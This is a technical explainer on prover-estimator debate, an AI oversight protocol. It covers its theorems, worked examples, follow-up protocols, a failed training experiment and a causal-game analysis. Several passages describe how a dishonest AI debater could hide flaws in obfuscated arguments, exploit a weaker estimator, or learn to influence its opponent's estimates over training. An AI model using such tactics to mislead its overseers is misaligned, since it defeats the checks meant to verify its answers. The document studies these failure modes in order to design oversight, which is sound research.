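When Alice claimed that RSA-2048 has no factors, Bob knew she was wrong but couldn't say where. Prover-estimator debate doesn't require him to find the flaw. He gives a probability for each of Alice's subclaims, and Alice chooses which one to examine next. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob spreads his doubt over the subclaims where it might be, and the rewards are designed so that Alice gains almost nothing by hiding it.

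The protocol first appeared in a June 2025 preprint whose main theorem contained an error. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem by redefining stability, the condition that small errors about subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarises the original theorem, and the comments under the post respond to that version.

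### The rules, round by round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Before the debate, the trainers fix the number of rounds, d, and the number of subclaims per round, q. They also fix a rule for combining answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are". Another number, ρ, sets how fast the rewards grow.

1. Alice answers the question with "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes". The trainers draw "yes" or "no" at random with Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.
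2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the earlier ones. Together, his numbers assign a probability to every combination of answers.
4. The trainers draw one combination with those probabilities and apply the combining rule to it. The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. If Bob had given the claim probability p and Alice said this was too low, she receives a fixed weight times (result − p). If she said it was too high, she receives the same weight times (p − result).
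5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and the next round begins at step 2.
6. After d rounds, a human judge decides the claim that is left. Alice says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the reward works as in step 4, with the judge's answer as the result.

The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice receives. The judge answers one question per debate. If that question concerns evidence that Alice has to supply, the evidence comes from a copy of her that hasn't seen the debate, so she can't tailor it to the path the debate took.

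Step 4 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.2, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.5. If Alice said that 0.2 was too low, she gains 0.3 times the weight on average, and if she said it was too high, she loses the same amount. If his probabilities are consistent, she gains nothing on average either way.

The weight is 1/ρᵈ in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each round until it reaches 1 at the judge's check. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, the opening payoff is 1/16, the three rounds have weights 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the judge's check has weight 1.

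### Stability and provability

The marginal probability of a subclaim is the total probability that Bob gives to the combinations in which it is true. His error on the subclaim is the distance between this number and the correct answer, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. An argument is ρ-stable if, whatever probabilities Bob gives,

error about the claim ≤ ρ × largest error about any subclaim.

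The error on the left is the probability that the combining rule gives the wrong result on a combination drawn from Bob's probabilities.

Suppose a claim depends on a majority of three subclaims, all of them true. The result is wrong only if at least two subclaims come out false. Bob makes this most likely by having exactly two come out false at a time, with probability ε/2 for each of the three pairs. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so his error on each is ε, and the majority is wrong with probability 3ε/2. He can't do better, because his error probabilities add up to 3ε and every wrong result requires at least two errors, so ρ = 3/2.

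If instead all three subclaims must hold, one false answer makes the conclusion wrong. Bob can make each subclaim come out false with probability ε, never two at once, so the conclusion is wrong with probability 3ε and ρ = 3.

| Combining rule | Correct answers | Wrong answers needed to change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | All true | 2 | 3/2 |
| Majority of three | Two true, one false | 1 | 2 |
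| All three must hold | All true | 1 | 3 |

For a larger unanimous majority, ρ stays below 2 however many subclaims there are. If every subclaim must hold, ρ equals their number.

The first preprint measured Bob's error on each subclaim given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones. A condition that covers only small errors at every step doesn't apply to a Bob whose errors occur together. Suppose all three subclaims are true, but his probabilities make all three come out false one time in ten and all three true otherwise. Once the first has come out false, he is completely wrong about the other two. But nine times out of ten, Alice sees no error larger than 0.1. Measuring error with marginal probabilities handles this case correctly. Bob's error is then 0.1 on each subclaim, and the majority is wrong with probability 0.1, within the limit of 3/2 × 0.1.

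The change affects the definition of stability. If three votes each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. The older theorem required arguments in which errors shrink like this. Errors that occur together don't shrink, so under the new definition ρ is never below 1. Errors may grow from subclaims to claims, but only by a known factor.

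The other condition is provability. An argument is provable if a single strategy available to Alice correctly answers the original question and every subclaim in the argument. A debater who is sure of a conclusion but can't answer the subclaims it rests on doesn't have a provable argument.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.1 of the paper has two halves.

- Completeness: if the right answer has a provable, ρ-stable argument, an honest Alice expects at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against every Bob, however much computing power he has.
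- Soundness: for every strategy available to Alice, there is a Bob with limited computing power who holds her average payoff over all questions to at most (share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a margin that can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller η requires a larger Bob. Only completeness needs stability and provability. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because a dishonest Alice who offers an unstable argument still gains nothing from it.

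### Why honesty pays

The proof of completeness follows Bob's error through the debate. Let eₖ be his error on the current claim when k rounds are left. Alice knows the right answer, so she correctly says whether his probability is too high or too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims implied the truth about the claim, she would gain eₖ/ρᵏ on average. They can miss the truth by at most ρ times his largest error on a subclaim. Alice picks the subclaim with that largest error, so it becomes eₖ₋₁. Her average reward for the round is therefore at least

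(eₖ − ρ × eₖ₋₁)/ρᵏ = eₖ/ρᵏ − eₖ₋₁/ρᵏ⁻¹.

When we add up the rounds from k = d to k = 1, each subtracted term cancels the first term of the next round. What remains is e_d/ρᵈ − e₀. The judge's check has weight 1 and pays e₀, which cancels the last subtracted term. The opening payment is worth (1 − e_d)/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, so in total Alice expects at least

(1 − e_d)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + e_d/ρᵈ.

Since ρ is at least 1, this is never less than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

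For example, let ρ = 2 and d = 3, and suppose the right answer is "yes" but Bob gives it only 0.2 probability. Every true claim in Alice's argument rests on a majority of three subclaims, two true and one false. To stay consistent with 0.2, Bob has to make the majority fail with probability 0.8. His best option is to make one or the other of the true subclaims false, with probability 0.4 each. Alice picks one of these, which he has given a probability of 0.6, so his error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4. If he keeps lying, it halves again in each round.

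| When Bob's lie ends | His probability for the current claim | Weight | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.2 | 1/8 | 0.8/8 = 0.1 |
| Round 2 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 0.4/4 = 0.1 |
| Round 3 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.2/2 = 0.1 |
| Judge's check | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

Bob loses 0.1 from the lie no matter when it ends, because the weight doubles each time his error halves. Alice also receives 0.2/16 = 0.0125 from the opening, for a total of 0.1125. If Bob had said 1 at the start and been accurate throughout, he would have lost only 1/16, or 0.0625.

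### Why hiding a flaw earns nothing

Brown-Cohen and Irving compare an obfuscated argument to a code change that puts all of its logic into one giant Python function. It is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are. For a version with numbers, suppose that a program has 27 parts and has failed a test. Both debaters know that exactly one part has a bug, but neither can tell which. Alice claims that all 27 are correct and splits them into three groups of nine, then three groups of three, then single parts. A judge can check one part. (In a real case there would be far too many parts for the debaters to go through.)

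Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which group to dispute, and Alice would win 26 times out of 27. In prover-estimator debate, he starts by giving her claim a probability of 0, so she gains nothing from the opening. He then says that exactly one of the three groups has the bug and that each is equally likely to have it, which gives each group a 2/3 probability of being correct. These estimates are consistent with 0, so on average she gains nothing from the first round either. Whichever group she picks, he spreads his doubt evenly again, so the next two probabilities are 8/9 and 26/27, and all of his probabilities are consistent.

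At the judge's check, Alice can say that 26/27 is too low. She gains 1/27 in 26 cases out of 27 and loses 26/27 in the other, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says it's too high. Bob never found the bug, but Alice would have received more, 1/16, if she had admitted at the start that the program had one.

The general proof can't assume that flaws are equally likely to be anywhere. Instead, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. This means that if she saw many sets of answers, some correct and some drawn from Bob's probabilities, no quick calculation using her own strategy would give noticeably different average results for the two kinds.

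This limits her rewards in two ways. Bob's answers to the new subclaims look correct to her, so on average the combining rule gives her almost the same reward as it would with the true answers. His earlier probability for the current claim also looked correct to her, so she can't predict which way it is wrong. Her reward from each round is therefore close to zero on average. The opening rewards her for agreeing with Bob, which on average is almost the same as rewarding her for agreeing with the truth. This is why the share of questions she answers correctly appears in the bound.

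To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some calculation based on Alice's strategy can tell his answers from the true ones, they adjust his probabilities to remove the difference, and repeat. This method is online gradient descent, and a standard result limits the number of adjustments needed. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers. The theorem proves that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him another way.

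Gurkenglas, a commenter on the 2025 post, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the 27-part program, she could keep choosing the group with the bug until only the faulty part was left. She would then say that Bob's estimate of 26/27 was too high and gain 26/27, fifteen times the reward for an honest answer. Irving replied that the theorem assumes the two debaters have the same heuristics, as copies of one model or similar models would. The proof uses this assumption when it lets Bob call on Alice's strategy. If Alice is a much stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

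### The price of a small margin

With ρ = 2, d = 3 and q = 3, an honest Alice who always has a provable, stable argument earns at least 1/16 = 0.0625. An Alice who answers 80 per cent of questions correctly earns at most 0.8/16 + η = 0.05 + η. The theorem therefore guarantees that the honest Alice earns more only if η is below 0.0125.

Bob's size, measured in logic gates that may each call on Alice's strategy, grows as

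q × 2^(2q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. With these numbers it is 3 × 64 × 9/0.000025 × n, or about 69 million × n, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For a question of 1,000 bits, that is about 69 billion gates. The complete argument ends in only 27 small claims, so people could check them all for much less.

The theorem is meant for much longer arguments, but even there the computation saved depends on ρ. Since η has to be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the factor 1/η² grows at least as fast as ρ²ᵈ. With unanimous majorities of three, ρ²ᵈ is 2.25ᵈ, while the full argument has 3ᵈ small claims, so a long enough debate takes less computation than checking them all. If all three subclaims must hold each time, ρ²ᵈ is 9ᵈ, and the bound on Bob's size exceeds the computation needed for an exhaustive check. Even ρ = 2 gives 4ᵈ, which also grows faster than the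 number of small claims when q is 3.

More subclaims per round would lower ρ relative to q, but Bob's size is exponential in q because he has to assign a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers. Going from three subclaims to ten makes him about 55,000 times as large, other things being equal. The theorem therefore keeps q fixed as questions get longer.

Soundness also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may receive a high reward for a wrong answer to one question if lower rewards on others bring the average down. An average guarantee can be enough to train her, since training responds to average rewards, but a user can't treat a high reward in one debate as proof that the answer is right.

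### Right answers without stable arguments

Suppose the 27-part program is flawless and Alice truthfully says so. Bob gives the same probabilities as before: 0 for the whole program, then 2/3, 8/9 and 26/27. His numbers are consistent, so she gains nothing from the rounds on average. The judge confirms that the last part is correct, and she receives 1/27, or 0.037. This is less than the 0.0625 that a stable argument would guarantee her, and Bob does better by lying than by telling the truth.

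The trainers could set ρ to 3, the value this argument needs. Bob would then lose more by lying than by being honest, but Alice's guaranteed reward would drop to 1/81. After 20 rounds of this kind, it would be about one ten-billionth, compared with one five-thousandth for unanimous majorities. A low payoff could therefore mean that Alice is giving wrong answers, or that she is giving right answers that rest on long chains in which every step must hold.

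Brown-Cohen and Irving offer one way to find stable arguments. Under the older definition, if each small claim judged by a human has enough independent evidence, a version of the argument that takes majority votes over the evidence is stable. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. But the judge would need some reason to believe that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether people can tell. For example, ten studies of caffeine provide less support than they seem to if all ten used the same faulty questionnaire.

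Beth Barnes, who reported the physics debates with Christiano in 2020, praised the formalisation in a comment on the post but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, though the 2026 version keeps it.

Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. They may be hard to construct for most claims, or honest debaters may usually have a compact, stable argument available. In the physics debates, the honest side might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might distinguish arguments in which the debaters could quickly find the faulty branch, if there were one, from arguments in which they couldn't. For example, debaters who understand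 a primality test could quickly find any flaw in the proof that it works. With such a protocol, judges could trust more of the long, unstable arguments that are correct.

Irving agreed with this comment and said experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Irving's group hoped to run more debates with human participants and to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Barnes favoured using well-trained judges who engage deeply, and setting a high standard, such as getting the right answer very reliably, rather than looking for a statistically significant improvement on a baseline.

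Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving about related protocols, asked Barnes why the paper shouldn't change people's minds. Pfau wondered whether Barnes already thought of obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, or doubted that the existence of a small Bob mattered in practice. Barnes replied that obfuscation had always been a completeness problem, since a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes thinks the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original report. The flawless program supports this view, because Bob can treat it exactly like the one with a bug, and the honest Alice then loses most of her reward.

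When asked for a claim without a stable argument, Barnes pointed to proofs in which every step must be correct, because the older definition required errors to shrink from subclaims to claims. The 2026 definition doesn't exclude such proofs outright, but it gives them a large ρ, which makes their rewards very small. Barnes added that stability trades off against compactness, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument provides evidence about which debater is dishonest.

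Irving replied that provability is also needed. Without it, Alice could turn a claim into arithmetic, as Shamir's proof does, and produce any amount of independent evidence for it, consisting of values she cannot calculate.

### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and debated multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger language models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the judge's answers and trained the prover with reinforcement learning.

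Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had the passage. A model with eight billion parameters did no better after four days of training.

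Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not due to small models, and that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that rewards honesty. They do not regard this as a refutation of the theory. The experiment is weak evidence for their conclusions. The prover was updated only once every five iterations, so at most 20 times in a 100-iteration run, and its behaviour hardly changed. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberately hidden flaws. The results do show that, regardless of incentives, small models lack skills the protocol requires, such as splitting a claim into relevant parts and giving calibrated probabilities.

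### An optimal protocol for stable arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random. Alice defends her answer to that subclaim in the next round. After d rounds, a human judges the last one.

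They measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which they show is equivalent to stability and also denote by ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, because 16 errors would still leave a majority of 50. Bob can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and find a wrong answer with a probability of at least 17/66, or about one in four. Here ρ is 66/17, or roughly 4. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, so Bob's chance may be only 1 in 50 and ρ is 50. If ρ were limited to 4, she would lose immediately, even if she was right.

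For other combining rules, Bob solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find the probabilities with which to pick subclaims. These probabilities give him at least a 1/ρ chance of following an error down to the next level. If Alice's first answer is wrong, he therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that minimum is 1/1,024, so 4,714 debates are enough for him to catch her with 99 per cent probability. The full argument would contain 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, small claims.

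This improves on prover-estimator debate in several ways. The guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one holds only on average. Bob's method doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, so it doesn't matter who commits first. He needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to estimate whether they are true. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both players and expect it to be easier to train than the equilibrium in prover-estimator debate.

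The protocol still assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim, that everyone has agreed on the combining rule, and that neither Alice nor the judge makes mistakes. If each debate had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in a mistaken verdict against an honest Alice, she would have about a 99 per cent chance of losing at least one of the 4,714 debates. Trainers would have to compare her loss rate with the rate expected from error alone, which takes more debates.

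Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as one checker that sees the whole argument and can ask the oracle m questions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two of the small claims use the same question, then some other set of human answers reverses the conclusion. The checker notices this change with probability at most m/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time with both sets of answers needs at least 1,004 questions. The bound applies to each argument separately, which is why they call their protocol instance-optimal.

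Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this, even though its verifier needs only one human answer, because the bound also counts Bob's questions to the oracle. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to predict the human answer at every step, which would mean 9.5 billion predictions here.

For arguments in which every step must hold, ρ equals q, so ρᵈ is the number of small claims in the whole argument. No protocol of this kind can save more than a constant factor over checking all of them. Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the limit. A protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol doesn't use. Or it might use some structure in human judgement beyond the answers people give, although they think it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgement like code.

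## Prover-estimator debate written as a causal game: who commits first

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate provides one honest Alice who does well against every Bob, but a separate Bob for each Alice. The earlier theorems don't have this asymmetry.

| Result | What it provides | What a debater must know about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE theorem (2018) | A winning move at every turn of a finite game, for whoever defends the right answer | What the opponent has said so far |
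| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | One honest strategy for each side, which usually wins against every opponent | What the opponent has said so far |
| Prover-estimator debate (2026) | One honest Alice for all Bobs, and a different Bob for each Alice | For Alice, what Bob has said so far; for Bob, Alice's whole strategy |

In the first two protocols, the honest strategies don't depend on who the opponent is, so it doesn't matter which debater commits first. The order does matter in the third, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe play as a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads and Bob follows.

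### Where the 5ε comes from

In an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob's reply to any strategy Alice might choose gets him within α of his best possible payoff, and Alice's strategy gets her within α of hers, given how Bob would reply.

Theorem 6.1 guarantees an honest Alice a reward of w = 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Theorem 6.2 sets the soundness margin η to εw for a small ε. It assumes that α is below εw, and that provability and stability each hold on all but a fraction εw of questions. Under these conditions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every α-approximate equilibrium in which she leads.

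The proof relies on the tension between the two halves of Theorem 6.1. Suppose Alice answers a share γ of the questions wrongly in equilibrium.

1. By soundness, some Bob holds her average reward to (1 − γ)w + εw. The equilibrium Bob does almost as well, so she gets at most (1 − γ)w + εw + α.
2. By completeness, she could have been honest and earned w on every question with a provable, stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow 2εw for the exceptions, so honesty would bring her at least w − 2εw, however Bob replied.
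3. Her equilibrium strategy is within α of her best option, so it earns at least w − 2εw − α.

Putting the first and third steps together gives

w − 2εw − α ≤ (1 − γ)w + εw + α,

so γw ≤ 3εw + 2α. Since α is below εw, γ is below 5ε.

With ρ = 2 and d = 3, w is 1/16. If ε is 1 per cent, Alice gets more than 95 per cent of the questions right, but provability and stability must each hold on 99.94 per cent of questions, and both η and α are at most 0.000625. Bob's size grows as 1/η², so halving ε makes him about four times as large.

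Trainers can also use the first step to estimate Alice's accuracy from her average reward. If that reward is v, her share of right answers is at least (v − η − α)/w. With the same numbers, an average reward of 0.06 means that at least 94 per cent of her answers are right. This only works if Bob is close to his best reply, because a dishonest Alice could also earn 0.06 against a badly trained Bob.

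### Why Bob has to follow

In the soundness proof, Bob is a circuit whose gates can call Alice's strategy, so he can be defined only after her strategy is fixed.

Take again the program with one bug among its 27 parts, and an Alice who can find the bug and always picks the group that contains it. A Bob who spreads his doubt evenly loses to her, but a Bob designed for her can run a copy of her on the three groups and see which one she picks. He gives that group a probability of 0 and the other two a probability of 1. This is consistent with the 0 he gave the whole program, so she gains nothing from the round. If he does the same in every round, he ends with a probability of 0 for a part that really is faulty, and she gains nothing there either. (The general proof also has to handle an Alice whose choice depends on Bob's numbers.)

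An honest Alice loses nothing by committing first, because her strategy works against every Bob. If Bob committed first, he would need a strategy that works against every Alice, and Theorem 6.1 doesn't provide one.

### The game node by node

Prover-estimator debate with one round of subclaims has the following nodes, apart from the rewards. Q is the question and J is the judge's answer, as in the earlier diagram of debate.

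| Node | Who sets it | Arrows in from |
|---|---|---|
| Q, the question | Chance | None |
| A, "yes" or "no" | Alice | Q |
| P, Bob's opening probability | Bob | Q |
| Z₁, the trainers' first draw | Chance | P |
| S₁, whether P is too high or too low | Alice | Q, P |
| C, the subclaims | Alice | Q, P |
| P′, probabilities for the subclaims | Bob | Q, P, C |
| Z₂, the trainers' second draw | Chance | P′ |
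| K, the subclaim to examine | Alice | Q, C, P′ |
| S₂, whether Bob's probability for K is too high or too low | Alice | Q, C, P′, K |
| E, the evidence for that subclaim | A copy of Alice | Q and the item requested |
| J, the judge's answer | Chance | C, K, E |

Count "too low" as +1 and "too high" as −1. Alice then has three utility nodes, and Bob has the same three with the signs reversed:

- opening: 1/ρ² if Z₁ matches A, and otherwise 0
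- consistency: S₁ × (result of applying the combining rule to Z₂ − P)/ρ
- judge's check: S₂ × (J − Bob's probability for K).

Bob's probabilities P′ affect his rewards along two paths in the graph. One goes through the second draw to the consistency reward, and the other goes through the subclaim Alice picks to the judge's check. The weights determine whether a lie that gains him reward along one path loses him more along the other, and they are part of the game's parameterisation, not its graph.

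No information link connects S₁ and P′. Alice commits to a direction before she sees Bob's new probabilities, and Bob chooses them without knowing the direction, so these two decisions are effectively simultaneous.

### Policies that respond to policies

An information link from Alice's decision to Bob's means that Bob observes the subclaims she offers on this question, but not what she would have offered on another. An ordinary graph has the same nodes and arrows whether Bob was trained against this particular Alice or learned his policy elsewhere, so it can't express this difference, which Theorem 6.2 depends on.

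The usual equilibrium concepts don't make any player a leader either. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) note in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that earlier work on these graphs concentrated on Nash equilibrium, and they add two stricter versions. Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out, and trembling-hand perfect equilibrium requires strategies that remain best replies when the other players make small mistakes. In the deterrence game, if the adversary moves first and the deterrer then decides whether to retaliate, the deterrer would lose 1,000 by retaliating and only 1 by backing down. Subgame perfection therefore excludes the threat to retaliate, whereas a Stackelberg leader who can bind itself to retaliate relies on it.

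Hammond and colleagues, in their paper on causality in games, write that a graph's edges give an incomplete picture. They therefore use a mechanised graph, which gives every node an extra parent. A decision's extra parent is its decision rule, and any other node's is its parameterisation. Arrows into a decision rule show what the agent takes into account when choosing that rule.

In the job-market game, the firm's best rule for hiring graduates depends on how many workers are hard-working and on which of them go to university. Arrows therefore run to the firm's decision rule from the parameters for temperament and from the worker's decision rule. An arrow also runs back from the firm's rule to the worker's, which creates a loop. Ordinary causal graphs don't permit loops, but a mechanised graph permits them among the nodes it adds for rules and parameters. A solution is any set of rules that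 fits all the dependencies at once. If the worker and the firm each choose a best reply, the solutions are the Nash equilibria.

One decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can make an optimal choice of the second no longer optimal. Koller and Milch introduced this idea and a graphical test for it. We add the first rule to the graph as a parent of its decision, then look for an open path from the rule to rewards that the second decision affects, given the second decision and what the agent making it observes.

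In the ordinary debate diagram, only the rules for later statements are relevant to Bob's reply, because he has already heard the question and Alice's earlier statements. We can therefore solve the game backwards from the last statement, which is how optimal play works in the 2018 theorem. In prover-estimator debate, the rules for S₁ and P′ are relevant to each other, because neither debater sees the other's choice. This loop prevents us from working backwards through the decisions one at a time.

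Like the test for value of information, the relevance test has the weakness of assuming that agents can compute anything their observations imply. In the factoring debate, suppose Alice secretly knows the factors and always splits the range so that the smaller factor falls in the left half. Under the test, her rule for a split she has already made is irrelevant to Bob, because N determines where the factor is. But if Bob can't factor N, knowing her rule would let him win.

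### Leaders in a mechanised graph

An arrow from Alice's policy to Bob's means that he adapts to her, but it doesn't show whether she anticipates this. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) distinguishes the two cases. An agent with best-response rationality takes the other policies as given. An agent with first-mover rationality chooses its policy assuming the others will then adjust to it, so it needs beliefs about which other parts of the system are agents and what they want.

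In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and share a single payoff.

| | Second agent chooses 0 | Second agent chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First agent chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

If both choose 0, neither can gain by changing alone, so best-response rationality allows this outcome as well as the better one. A first mover expects the other agent to follow, so it chooses 1. If both agents have first-mover rationality and accurate beliefs, only the better outcome remains, and Jørgensen and colleagues show that we can then treat the pair as one agent maximising the shared payoff. Alice in Theorem 6.2 is a first mover in this sense, and her follower's payoff is the negative of hers.

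The control test can rule out an incentive under every parameterisation, but only if the other agents' policies are held fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues study a learning system made up of an actor and a critic. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. That action changes the state of the world, which affects the actual reward. No path runs from the action through the state to the prediction, so the test finds no incentive for the actor to influence the state. But the critic adapts its predictions to the actual rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor and critic together act like a single agent maximising the reward, which does have an incentive to influence the state.

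In prover-estimator debate, no path runs from Alice's answer A to Bob's opening probability P, so her answer can't change his estimate within a single debate. Her answers can still change his estimates over training, because Bob adapts to the way she answers. Training may therefore reward Alice for influencing P even though the graph of a single debate shows no incentive to do so.

### What it costs to commit first

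In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Suppose the leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whichever side the leader commits to, the follower shows the other, and the leader loses 1.

Now let the leader commit to showing heads with probability p. The follower knows p but not how the coin will land. The leader expects 2p − 1 if the follower shows heads and 1 − 2p if the follower shows tails. The follower chooses whichever is lower, so the leader gets

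−|2p − 1|.

This is highest when p = ½, where it is 0. The leader would also get 0 if the two players chose simultaneously, or if the other player had to commit to a probability first.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that order doesn't matter in a finite two-player zero-sum game if both players can randomise over all their strategies, but it can matter if they can't. In prover-estimator debate, each player chooses from a finite set of functions, such as all language models of a given architecture and size. Theorem 6.1 guarantees a Bob for each single Alice in her set, but doesn't cover an Alice whom the trainers pick at random from several. If it also guaranteed a Bob for every such mixture, the minimax theorem would give one randomised Bob who satisfied the soundness bound against every Alice, and he could safely commit first.

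### Debaters who can't remember the debate

The copy of Alice that supplies the evidence E sees only the question and the item the judge needs. Without this rule, she could support a subclaim by saying that a caffeine study had 40 participants, then say it had 400 in a debate that took another path. The soundness proof requires her evidence to be consistent across all the paths a debate could take.

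In a causal game, Alice and her copy are one agent with imperfect recall. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imperfect recall. A forgetful agent has separate rules for two decisions but can't recall what it saw or did at the first when it makes the second. An absent-minded agent can't tell whether it has already acted, so it uses one rule for both decisions. The copy that supplies E is forgetful. The copies that supply random numbers in doubly-efficient debate would be absent-minded if they received an identical prompt at every step.

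Both kinds of imperfect recall can leave even a zero-sum game without a Nash equilibrium when the agent randomises separately at each decision. Fox and colleagues give a version of matching pennies in which one player submits a move in advance and must confirm it on the day, but has forgotten it by then. If the two moves differ, this player forfeits. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the forgetful player's only best replies are heads both times or tails both times. But an opponent facing either reply would stop tossing a fair coin, and the forgetful player would then want to switch.

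Suppose a forfeit scores −1, like any other loss. If the forgetful player commits first, the best plan is to choose heads with probability ½ each time. The two moves then disagree half the time, and the player wins a quarter of the games, for an average score of −½. If the opponent commits first, to a fair coin, the forgetful player can choose heads twice and average 0. So the order matters even though both players can randomise. The order would not matter if the forgetful player could toss one coin at the start and use the result for both moves.

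This is an example of a general result. Every finite game of this kind has a Nash equilibrium if each agent can randomise once, at the start, over complete plans. If agents randomise separately at each decision, Fox and colleagues can guarantee an equilibrium when each agent's own decision rules form no loop of strategic relevance. Alice's rules do form a loop, because her choice of S₂ depends on what evidence her copy will give and the best evidence to give depends on S₂, but neither decision has a link to the other.

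An absent-minded agent can benefit from randomising separately at each decision. In Fox and colleagues' example, a driver comes to two identical exits and can't remember whether they have passed the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver with a fixed plan gets at most 1. A driver who leaves at each exit with probability 1/3 expects ⅔ × ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × ⅔ × 1 = 4/3.

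Theorem 6.2 relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, not a Nash equilibrium. Both strategy sets are finite, so Bob has a best reply to each of Alice's strategies, and at least one of her strategies does best given those replies. A Stackelberg equilibrium therefore always exists. Forgetting doesn't disadvantage an honest Alice, since true evidence doesn't depend on how the debate went.

### Reaching an equilibrium

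To train debaters towards an equilibrium in which Alice leads, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice learns against a Bob who is playing close to his best reply. Guan and Hou updated the prover less often than the estimator, but their estimator still learned little.

The proof is little help in finding such a Bob, since it builds him from true answers that the trainers don't have, and it doesn't show how long training would take. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do estimate how many debates it takes before Alice's rewards carry a useful signal. The number grows as ρᵈ, whereas under the older rules it grows as qᵈ if Bob guesses which subclaim to dispute. For 20 rounds of unanimous majorities of three, that is about 3,300 debates instead of 3.5 billion, before allowing for noise in the rewards.

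Learning may not reach a game's equilibrium, even when that equilibrium is known. If the players of matching pennies take turns switching to their best reply, they cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails forever. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe equilibria and are not suited to analysing such cycles.

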